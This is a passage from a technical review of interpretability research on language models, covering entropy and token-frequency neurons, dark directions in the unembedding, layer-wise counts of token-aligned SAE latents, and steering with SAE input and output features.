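The same geometry explains the large weights. If the stream has length 1 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length a, the new length is √(1 + a²). Doubling the length requires an a of about 1.7. Lowering the logits by 10 per cent takes a vector nearly half as long as the stream, while a vector a tenth as long as the stream lowers them by only 0.5 per cent. A neuron with small output weights could therefore have little effect this way. This assumes that the stream has no component in the neuron's direction beforehand. If it does, a neuron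 that adds to that component lengthens the stream faster, and one that writes in the opposite direction can shorten the stream and make the model *more* confident.

In models with LayerNorm, the logits don't all shrink by exactly the same factor, because LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector after the division, and the part of each logit that comes from this vector doesn't shrink. RMSNorm adds no such vector.

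### The evidence from GPT-2 small

Stolfo and colleagues picked six entropy neurons from the last layer of GPT-2 small. They looked for large output weights and a low variance of the neuron's effects across the vocabulary (the same statistic that indicates a partition neuron when it is high). They compared these six with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For each neuron, they replaced its activation n with its average n̄, which changes the final residual vector from x to

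x′ = x + (n̄ − n) w_out

The neuron's total effect is the average absolute change in the model's loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Its direct effect is the same average, but computed with the normalization still dividing by the standard deviation of the original x. The two effects should be nearly equal if the neuron works by moving particular logits, while the direct effect would be zero if it works only by changing the divisor.

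The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but the difference was large for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of W_U to find out where the neurons write. The decomposition splits the 768-dimensional stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which W_U stretches a vector along that direction. The singular values drop sharply to almost zero near the 755th direction, so W_U shrinks vectors along the last dozen or so directions to almost nothing. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions.

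For each neuron in the last layer, ρ is the fraction of the output vector's length that lies in the bottom 12 directions. A randomly oriented vector would have a ρ of about 0.12. The neurons with the highest ρ were also those whose effect depended most on the normalization. Because ρ is computed from the weights alone and this dependence was measured by ablation in the running model, the result connects the weights to the behaviour.

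Training leaves some directions almost unread, which is odd because the model gives up some of its capacity to express predictions. Dropout may be part of the reason. It randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which rewards a model for storing information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The one with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. They expect entropy neurons to be more common in models trained with dropout, but they didn't count them in the two versions.

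The strongest entropy neuron, number 2378, shows how the mechanism works as a hedge. Over many tokens, the neuron slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents large losses where the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, for example, the model confidently but wrongly predicts that "Mes" will continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activity limits the loss.

### Other models, and another use of the weak directions

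Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, they ablated last-layer neurons on 4,000 tokens. Ablating some of these neurons changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the model's top token, and those neurons were the ones that depended on the normalization.

Normalization accounts for about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the effect must come from ordinary changes to particular logits, so "entropy neuron" describes only part of what the neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap, but they did not isolate the cause.

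Other components besides entropy neurons also use the weak directions. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5 per cent of W_U's directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA2 (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model), and calls signals there "dark" because the logit lens can hardly detect them. Filtering these signals out after an early layer made the predictions much worse, so the model does use them.

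The reason is that an attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the text, even when nothing in it is relevant. In that case, the head directs most of its attention to the first token, called an attention sink. In the 13B model, an early feed-forward layer writes a long, almost entirely dark vector at the first position, and heads direct their unneeded attention there. The vector stays until the last few layers remove it. Cancedda checked this by swapping dark components between different texts at the same position. This leaves the first position unchanged, since it always holds the same special token, and the dark directions then no longer stood out as important.

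W_U's weak directions are therefore useful long before the last layer. A model can store a strong signal in them without disturbing its next-token prediction, until a component such as an attention head or the normalization responds to the signal.

### Neurons that follow token frequency

Shrinking all logits moves a prediction towards a uniform distribution. But some tokens are far more common than others, so when a model has no information about the next token, its best prediction is the token frequency distribution, meaning each token's share of ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that move predictions towards or away from this distribution. They started with Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. The less confident this model is, the closer its prediction tends to be to the token frequencies.

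The list v_freq represents token frequency. Its entry for each token is the logarithm of that token's frequency minus the average of these logarithms over all tokens. A pure token-frequency neuron would add some multiple c of this list to the logits. This multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power c, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If c = 0.5 and one token is 400 times as common as another, the ratio of the common token's probability to the rarer one's grows by a factor of 20. A negative c lowers this ratio.

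To identify such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues again compared total and direct effects, this time by ablating a neuron while holding the logits' component along v_freq fixed. If the neuron's effect on the loss shrinks, it was acting partly through frequency. They highlight five neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M whose effect shrinks substantially, and found more in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small. In the latter two models, frequency accounts for about 60 per cent of the effect of the clearest examples, so even these neurons also affect the loss in other ways. In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons change the distance to the frequency distribution more than the token-frequency neurons do.

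Neuron 417, a token-frequency neuron in Pythia 410M, lowers the model's confidence and moves its prediction towards the token frequencies. It suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, although one would expect the opposite. The table shows how this can happen with an invented vocabulary of three tokens, with values given as percentages. The neuron acts with c = −1, so it divides each probability by the token's frequency before rescaling.

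| Token | Frequency | Confident in a common token: before | After | Confident in a rare token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 | 90 | 76 | 8 | 1 |
| "cat" | 30 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| "zebra" | 10 | 2 | 10 | 90 | 98 |

When the model gives "the" even more probability than its high frequency warrants, lowering the probability of common tokens brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is on average biased towards common tokens. The model's final output may not have this bias, though, since neuron 417 may correct it. When the model is confident in a rare token, neuron 417 increases that confidence.

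### Repeated text

Repeated text is a good test of confidence because the model can predict most of it by copying. It copies with attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. This can make the model overconfident, since the next "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may well precede a different name.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. Loss and entropy fell on the copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed considerably. They then capped each neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens. Capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy on the copy by up to 70 per cent, so this neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Capping two of the others slightly raised the entropy, as would happen if those neurons shorten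 the residual stream. The effect of neuron 2378 was smaller in 1,000 natural passages that repeat a sequence of only six tokens, where capping it lowered the entropy by at most 20 per cent.

Another neuron, 2870, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when the rest is least certain to follow.

The entropy neurons depend on the induction heads. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token, which in effect switches the head off, the average activation of neuron 2378 on the copy fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. That average doesn't identify which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating. The signal isn't enough on its own, because adding it during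 the first half of the passage had little effect. For five of the six neurons, the signal also seems to pass through other components in later layers.

Token-frequency neurons also respond to repetition. In Pythia 410M, four of the six that Stolfo and colleagues examined became much more active on the copy. Neuron 417 lowers confidence on ordinary text, but limiting it on the copy surprisingly made the model less confident. This may be because an exact copy lets the model predict even rare tokens confidently, so making common tokens less likely removes the alternatives. The last two columns of the table suggest this explanation, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test it.

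### Broad over the vocabulary, of unknown density

Both kinds of neuron act on nearly the whole vocabulary. An entropy neuron rescales every logit, and a token-frequency neuron moves every logit whose token is more or less common than average. Neither promotes a specific token the way the "st" neuron promotes "rag". The two kinds may use opposite ends of W_U's singular value spectrum. Cancedda notes that in LLaMA2, the direction with the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency. Entropy neurons write into the directions with the smallest singular values. But researchers have identified token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, so this link still needs to be tested in a single model.

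Stolfo and colleagues do not report how often these neurons are active, and their ablations can't show it. The ablations replace a neuron's activation with its average, so they detect only departures from that average. A neuron that is active on every token with varying strength could have the same measured effect as one that is inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few.

### Later tests of the mechanism

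If entropy neurons work through the final division, they should stop working in a model without one. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They removed GPT-2's normalization steps one by one, replacing each varying divisor with a fixed number, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons were the same before and after, and they kept their characteristic weights. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy by more than 3 per cent while changing the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the model without normalization, ablating them changed neither. Fine-tuning a model in the same way but with its normalization in place weakened the neurons without disabling them, so they stopped working because the division was missing.

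The models without normalization were also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, or by about 12 per cent. The loss of entropy neurons is an obvious suspect, but Baroni and colleagues found that it can't be the whole cause. In GPT-2 small, ablating three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned model with normalization brought its entropy down to that of the model without, yet the losses of the two models still differed by about 2 per cent. (They describe GPT-2 XL as an exception to the pattern, but their wording of the exception matches what they report for GPT-2 medium, so the XL result is unclear.)

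Removing normalization from GPT-2 raised its loss by only 0.03 to 0.1 on a filtered sample of the Pile. The model can therefore learn to predict nearly as well without the mechanism that entropy neurons rely on, even if its confidence becomes less reliable.

Normalization also affects attention heads. Baroni and colleagues compared each GPT-2 small head's true effect on the correct token's logit with an estimate that keeps the normalization divisor fixed. The estimate's average error was about half the size of the true effect. The 100 random neurons showed no such gap, possibly because a whole head can write a much longer vector than a typical neuron.

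Entropy neurons also exist in newer models. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, identified them in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B by their low variance and high ρ. They make up 0.07% to 0.15% of last-layer neurons. In Llama-3-8B their output weights are smaller than those of other neurons, so the definition does not require large weights. Given the geometry above, each of these neurons should have less influence on confidence.

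Tighidet and colleagues tested whether these neurons restrain copying, as the induction experiments suggest. They gave the models false statements followed by the same sentence left incomplete, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from what it learned in training, or give another answer. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations with their averages changed the type of answer in only 0.1 to 1 per cent of cases. Depending on the model, this was a larger effect than 91 to 99 per cent of random sets of neurons had. The clearest shift was among answers that had matched neither source. Of these, 6.2 per cent in Llama-3-8B, 2.5 per cent in Phi-1.5 and none in Mistral-7B changed to the copied word.

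The experiment only weakly supports the confidence mechanism, because the researchers always took each model's top token, and dividing all logits by the same number can't change which token is on top. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which use RMSNorm, the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits must have changed the answers. In models with LayerNorm, the constant it adds after the division could also have contributed.

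Entropy neurons might also explain why post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, often changes how confident the model is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selects ten entropy neurons from the last layer of each model and finds that base and post-trained versions largely share them, with very similar output weights. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But output weights determine only a neuron's effect when it is active. Post-training could change the model's confidence by changing how strongly the same neurons activate, even if their output weights stayed the same.

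## How many latents line up with particular tokens at each depth in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Unlike entropy neurons, which favour no token, some latents line up with one word and its variants, such as "pull", "Pull" and "pulled". In *Beyond Activation Patterns*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted such latents at every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using only the weights. They used 100 public SAEs, one for the residual stream at the end of each layer. Each Gemma SAE has about 16,000 latents and each Llama SAE about 32,000.

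These counts cover everything in the residual stream, including what earlier layers added, whereas the neuron counts cover only what one layer adds. Token-aligned latents can therefore become more common in layers where prediction neurons become rarer.

### Two projections and three tests

For each latent, Liu and Deng compute two lists of scores, with one entry per vocabulary token:

output scores = W_U · FinalNorm(w_dec)

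input scores = W_E · w_enc

Here w_dec and w_enc are the latent's decoder and encoder vectors. The output scores are the direct logit effect, except that they apply the final normalization (FinalNorm) to the decoder vector as if it were the whole residual stream. The input scores estimate how strongly the latent would respond if the residual stream held only a token's embedding, which is nearly true in the earliest layers.

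Starting from 23 candidate statistics, Liu and Deng kept three that overlap only moderately. A latent counts as token-aligned ("semantic", in their term) if it passes all three tests. The cut-offs for the output scores are:

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar spelling among the top ten tokens, at least | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| Similar embeddings among the top ten tokens, at least | 0.292 | 0.332 | 0.092 |
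| Entropy over the top 100 tokens, at most (nats) | 0.61 | 0.55 | 2.91 |

The spelling test uses the Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character edits needed to turn one token into another. Liu and Deng divide this distance by the length of the longer token, subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity, and average the similarity over all pairs. The threshold is low enough that a latent can pass without promoting variants of a single word. For example, the tokens " red", "red", " blue", " green" and " yellow" average about 0.30, partly because short words share letters by chance.

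The embedding test averages the cosine between the top tokens' vectors, so it measures whether the model itself represents the tokens as similar.

The entropy test uses a softmax to turn the 100 highest scores into probabilities. The cut-offs for Gemma correspond to an even split between about two tokens, and the cut-off for Llama corresponds to an even split among about 18. The entropy depends on the scale of the scores as well as their pattern. If the top token leads each of the other 99 by 8, the entropy is 0.29 nats, but halving every score raises it to 3.6 nats. The gap between Gemma and Llama may therefore come partly from the scale of their logits.

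All three tests use only the highest-scoring tokens, so a latent can fail them and still have a clear meaning. A latent that mainly suppresses a coherent set of tokens fails unless the tokens it promotes are also coherent. The moment test can detect such latents through negative skew. A latent that raises several hundred related tokens by about the same amount also fails, because its top-100 entropy is close to the maximum of 4.6.

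### A U-shape in Gemma 2 and two opposite slopes in Llama 3.1

In both Gemma models, the share of latents that pass on output scores is high near the input, falls through the middle layers and rises again towards the end. In layer 5 of the 9B model, for instance, 44 per cent pass. In Llama, the share that pass on output scores starts near zero and climbs steadily to more than half in the last layer. The share of Llama latents that pass on input scores is very high in the first layers and becomes negligible after about a third of the network.

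| Model | Embeddings | Output scores: average pass rate | Input scores: average pass rate | Pattern over depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Tied | 24.01% | 24.66% | U-shape for both |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tied | 25.62% | 25.16% | U-shape for both |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untied | 20.8% | 8.9% | Output rises, input falls |

(A February 2026 version of the paper put the Llama averages at 23.3 and 11.8 per cent.)

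Liu and Deng attribute the contrast to Gemma's tied embeddings. In the early layers of any transformer, the residual stream still consists largely of token embeddings, so the latents there resemble rows of W_E. In Gemma, these latents also score well as predictors of the tokens they represent, so the left arm of its U-shape mostly reflects the input. In Llama, early latents align with W_E but have almost no alignment with W_U.

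The two projections are also less independent in Gemma. Because Gemma's embeddings are tied, a latent with identical encoder and decoder vectors would have equal input and output scores, apart from the normalization. In Gemma 2 9B, the average cosine between the two vectors is about 0.8, though only about 0.55 in early layers, so the U-shape in one score is only partly independent evidence of the U-shape in the other. In Llama, the cosine is well below Gemma's at every depth.

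### Whether late layers revert to tokens

Llama's late latents line up with the output vocabulary, which its early latents hardly matched, and do not line up with the input vocabulary again. Its late layers therefore do not return to the token-like features of its early layers, although that description could fit Gemma.

In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors can be nearly unrelated. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared these vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found that they were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.012. The best rotation of one matrix onto the other raised the average to 0.44, and the best linear map raised it to 0.57, so the two matrices do share some structure. Lopardo and colleagues did not measure Llama 3.1.

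Lopardo and colleagues also compared these matrices with the single matrix of a tied OLMo-1B. After a linear map, the tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The tied matrix thus resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix, though the model also uses it to embed input tokens. They trace this to the start of training, when the gradients from the output side are much larger. By step 20,000 in the untied model, the output matrix had a cosine of 0.56 with its starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. Scaling up the input gradients in a tied model reduced the bias toward the output matrix, which supports this explanation.

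The Llama results warrant caution because the input test detects a token only if it is still represented in the coordinates of W_E. Later layers may keep information about the current token in a transformed form, and a latent that reads this form would fail the test. The results therefore show that late latents don't return to the input directions, but not how many of them still track the input token.

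The other reason is that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 differ in much more than tying, including their training data and their SAEs. Tying almost certainly explains Gemma's left arm, since the stream starts out as rows of the same matrix that later converts it to logits. Liu and Deng's conclusion that untying *causes* the model to specialize is less certain. The two OLMo-1B models would make a closer comparison, although they too were trained on different versions of their dataset.

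The number of latents that line up with particular tokens should rise somewhat towards the end of any model. When a model confidently predicts a token, its final residual stream has to point towards that token's row in W_U to make the logit high. An SAE that rebuilds this stream from a few latents at a time will tend to learn such directions. It is harder to predict how early the rise begins and how many latents in the last layer still don't line up with a token.

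### A quarter of latents, by a relative standard

Liu and Deng report that about a quarter of latents directly predict output tokens. This figure depends heavily on how they set the cut-offs. The scores show no gap between token-aligned latents and the rest, so they set each score's cut-off at its median in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network (layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 27 in the 9B and layer 20 in Llama). They then applied the same cut-offs to every other layer.

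By construction, half of the latents in the chosen layer pass each test. The share passing all three would be 12.5 per cent if the scores were independent and 50 per cent if they ranked the latents identically. In Gemma 2 9B, the average rank correlations between the scores lie between 0.53 and 0.69. If the scores are roughly normal, this implies that about 26 to 31 per cent of latents in the chosen layer pass all three tests, regardless of how token-like they are. If every latent in a model were twice as coherent, the cut-offs would be higher and the pass rate in that layer would be much the same.

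The average pass rates fall as the cut-off rises. In Gemma 2 2B, 50.4 per cent of latents would have passed on output scores if Liu and Deng had used the 25th percentile, and only 9.9 per cent if they had used the 75th. The ranking of layers by output pass rate is much more stable: across this range, its correlation with the original ranking is at least 0.95 in all three models. The study therefore provides good evidence about which layers have more token-aligned latents by these criteria, but little about what share of latents is token-aligned.

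The input scores are harder to interpret. Their cut-offs come from early layers (3, 6 and 3), so a model's input and output pass rates follow different standards. Liu and Deng also do not normalize the encoder vector, which leaves the scores very small. As a result, the entropy cut-off for Gemma 2 2B is 4.6048 nats, just below the 4.6052 that 100 equal scores would give. At this scale, the entropy test measures how widely the top 100 scores are spread, and a longer encoder vector increases the spread without changing which tokens the latent favours. If encoder vector length varies between layers, that alone could change the input pass rate.

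### Agreement with a language-model judge

To check that the tests pick out coherent sets of tokens, Liu and Deng asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct whether each sampled latent's top five tokens shared one meaning. In each of eight layers per model and projection, they sampled 1,000 latents that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three.

Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 across models and projections. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Since half of the sample had passed, random guessing would agree half the time, so a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to agreement on about 91 to 92 per cent of latents.

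The sample is easier to judge than a random one because it leaves out every latent that passed only one or two of the three tests. By the same reasoning as for the pass rates, these make up around four in ten latents in the layer that sets the cut-offs, and they are the hardest to classify. The judge also saw only tokens that the tests had used, so the agreement shows that the lists are coherent but not that the latents affect the model's predictions. On output scores, the judge found a shared meaning in about 8 to 14 per cent of the latents that failed all three tests.

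### What happens when the latents are removed

Liu and Deng used ablation to test how token-aligned latents affect predictions in eight layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 100 of these latents per layer and found a text that strongly activates each one. They cut the text off where the activation peaks, set the latent to zero and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. For comparison, they also ablated a latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, but had failed all three tests.

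Removing a token-aligned latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing the comparison latent changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. The token-aligned latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs.

Among latents that pass the same tests, those near the output have far more influence on the tokens they line up with. In Gemma, the median logit change was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. A change of 0.8 in one token's logit multiplies or divides that token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200. In Llama, the median rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30.

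The comparison favours the token-aligned latents because the target is always the token-aligned latent's own top token, which there is no particular reason to expect the other latent to move. Liu and Deng therefore also measured the change in the whole prediction, using the KL divergence. The median divergence was 0.016 to 0.38 for token-aligned latents and at most 0.005 for the others, so the difference does not depend on the choice of target.

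The token-aligned latents' other advantage affects both measures. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations that multiply them. They used texts where the token-aligned latent activated most strongly, while the comparison latent just had to be active. If the comparison latent's activation was a tenth as large, ablating it removed a vector a tenth as long. Part of the gap could therefore come from activation strength, and matching latents on activation times decoder length would show how much. Comparison latents were also harder to find in late Llama layers, with 92 matched pairs at layer 16 and 51 at layer 30.

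None of this measures density (how often a latent is active across text), because the projections use no text and each ablation uses a single text on which the latent is known to be active. The rise in Llama's output scores shows that late latents have more concentrated effects on the vocabulary, but these latents could equally be active more or less often than earlier ones.

### Latents that don't line up with tokens

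In the middle layers, most latents fail the output tests, but many affect how the next layer's attention heads move information. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder vector by the heads' query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. They then applied a softmax over all pairs of latents to simulate an attention pattern. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention goes to ten latents.

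Averaged across layers, 54 per cent of latents in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, against 10 per cent in Llama. They are most common towards the middle of the network, roughly where token-aligned latents are rarest, but the two groups overlap considerably. In Gemma and in Llama's later layers, token-aligned latents interact with attention only somewhat less strongly than other latents do. In Llama's early layers, latents aligned with the *input* vocabulary interact with it more strongly than the rest.

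The simulation makes each latent compete with every other latent in the SAE, but Liu and Deng estimate that only a few hundred might be active in a real text. Ablations still support the classification. Removing a query specialist changed the real attention pattern in the predicted head by a median KL divergence of 0.01 to 0.25, depending on the layer, versus less than 0.002 for comparison latents. Attention can't explain the latents that fail in the last layer, because no attention head follows them. Those latents may suppress tokens, shift a large part of the vocabulary or change the model's confidence.

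A latent can also promote a token indirectly, by helping to activate a later latent that points in a very different direction. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied such connections between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They looked for triples where a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the next feed-forward layer's output together predict a latent in the resulting stream. They then removed the feed-forward latent and counted the effect as strong if the predicted latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

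Droste and colleagues found 38,125 strong effects among 262,735 triples in Pythia. In 88 per cent of these, neither source latent's decoder vector had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target's. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, which covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, the figure was 54 per cent. Similar directions still helped predict strong effects. In Pythia, 70 per cent of the triples whose feed-forward latent closely matched the target showed a strong effect, compared with 15 per cent of all triples.

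The same asymmetry probably applies when comparing latents with tokens. Alignment with a token's row in W_U is good evidence that a latent influences that token, but a lack of alignment is only weak evidence that it doesn't, especially in the middle of the network. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a related pattern for transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer using sparse units. For features that don't depend on context, its descriptions from weights alone matched or beat those from activating texts.

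### Turnover from one layer to the next

A pass rate that rises with depth could come from latents gradually aligning with the output vocabulary or from new latents replacing old ones. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, tracked latents between adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated the activations of all 24,576 latents in one layer with those in the next. They say a latent "passes through" if it has a correlation of at least 0.95 with some latent in the next layer, and "disappears" if it doesn't. A latent with no such match in the previous layer "appears".

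One latent for words about panic persists from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and this share reaches about 80 per cent in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers build features for later use, and that the model drops them once it has used them. The high turnover near the output is also consistent with the model converting features into predictions, though the study doesn't test which tokens the new latents promote.

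The turnover is partly a product of the strict correlation threshold of 0.95. Suppose a rare latent has a counterpart that responds equally strongly to 89 per cent of the same tokens and to nothing else. Their correlation is the square root of 0.89, or about 0.94, so one latent counts as having disappeared and the other as new. The researchers chose the threshold by judging whether pairs of latents had equivalent descriptions, but the descriptions came from GPT-3.5 and were sometimes wrong. The SAEs were also trained separately, so they may divide the same information differently. The missing latents did not turn up in the part of the next layer's stream that its SAE failed to reconstruct, which is evidence against the SAE having simply missed them, but they could still have split or merged.

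The study also found that some general latents have more specialized successors in later layers. For example, a latent in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. A latent that responds in fewer contexts is active on fewer tokens, so if specialization were the general trend, later latents would have lower density. But Balcells and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not compare densities across layers. Their examples of specialization also come from the first eight of the model's twelve layers, well before the output.

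## Steering experiments that separate latents that read from latents that write

Ablation removes a latent that the model has activated itself. In steering, researchers instead raise a latent's activation and observe how the output changes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used steering to sort latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B into input features, which reflect the tokens that activate them, and output features, which mainly influence which tokens the model generates next.

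### Two scores from one list of tokens

Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder vector promotes most, according to the logit lens.

For the input score, Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the latent and find the token in each passage where its activation peaks. The score is the share of these peak tokens that are among the 20. A latent scores close to 1 if it activates on "primary" and its decoder vector lines up with "primary".

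For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's activation by ten times the largest activation that any latent has there. They then look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size |V|, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

and the output score is P with the push minus P without it.

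The rank hardly matters in this formula. A token of rank r can have a probability of at most 1/r, so the rank term lowers P by at most 1/|V|, or about 0.000004 for Gemma 2's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. Since the 20 tokens are usually unlikely after the neutral prompt, the output score is in effect the probability of the most likely one after steering. The score therefore partly measures how concentrated the probability is on a few tokens. A latent that divided all the probability evenly among 50 tokens would score only 0.02, even if it completely controlled the output.

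### Scores by depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of both models. In the first half of the network, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, input scores drop to near zero and output scores rise. Both scores are low in between, which is roughly where Liu and Deng, using only the weights, found the fewest token-aligned latents in Gemma.

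In the 2B model, a layer 8 latent that lines up with "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It represents the current word, which later layers use to predict the next one. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent that lines up with "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it promotes "hair" directly. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

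The depth pattern partly depends on how the scores work. The input score compares the tokens that activate a latent with a list made from W_U. In Gemma, this list identifies input tokens because the model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. In Llama 3.1, whose early latents barely align with W_U, input scores would probably be low even for latents that respond to a single word.

The input score measures whether a latent reads and writes the *same* tokens, so a low score in a late layer also doesn't mean that the latent's input is hard to describe. A latent that behaved like the "st" neuron would have an input score of zero because it reads one token and writes another.

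The rise in output scores also follows partly from the experiment's design. If the push is perpendicular to the residual stream and three times as long, their sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the decoder vector. In the last layer, the model's logits are then close to the scores used to pick the list of 20 tokens. An early latent's push passes through many more layers, which can change it before it affects the logits.

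### Latents that score high on both

Arad and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other and found that most latents lay close to one of the axes, with only a few scoring high on both. They give no exact count. The definitions favour this result. To score high on both, a latent must be active on certain tokens and also make those same tokens more likely to come next, and text seldom repeats a word immediately.

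The exceptions mostly behave like input features. A latent in layer 18 aligns with "contact", but steering with it produces "lenses". The model seems to continue as if it had just read "contact", and the output score is high only because "lenses" also happens to be among the latent's 20 tokens. Similarly, steering with a latent that aligns with "mission" produces "statement".

Arad and colleagues tested this with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two tokens occur together than chance would predict. For latents with input scores of at least 0.1, whatever their output score, the generated tokens tended to be ones that often occur with the latent's top token. For latents with only a high output score, the average mutual information was negative, probably because they generate the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself. The corpus had values for only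 100 to 200 token pairs per model, so the evidence is limited.

### Dropping latents with low output scores

To test whether output scores predict successful steering, Arad and colleagues generated up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counted how many of the 20 tokens associated with the steered latent appeared. For each latent, they used the steering strength that best balanced this count against fluency. Across all latents, a text contained 0.5 to 0.6 of the associated tokens on average. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size did not improve it significantly.

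Depth explains some of the improvement, because choosing latents only from roughly the last 40 per cent of layers gave an average of about 0.8. Filtering within those layers raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, so late layers also contain many latents that steer poorly towards their own top tokens. The test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

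AxBench, a steering benchmark, avoids this circularity. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the intended concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the final score is their harmonic mean. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
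|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with output scores of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores, but filtering improved on their own unfiltered run by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose latents failed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include them.

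Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combined the output score with labelled data. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to topic tags on Stack Exchange posts by comparing how often each latent was active in posts with and without the tag, then dropped latents with output scores below 0.001. SAE steering with the remaining latents came close to LoRA on AxBench. The labels also described the latents' effects surprisingly well when they used only the interpretability-based steps. Activations may therefore be a better guide to a latent's effect than Arad and colleagues conclude, at least when researchers have labelled text for comparison.

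### Whether interpretable latents steer better

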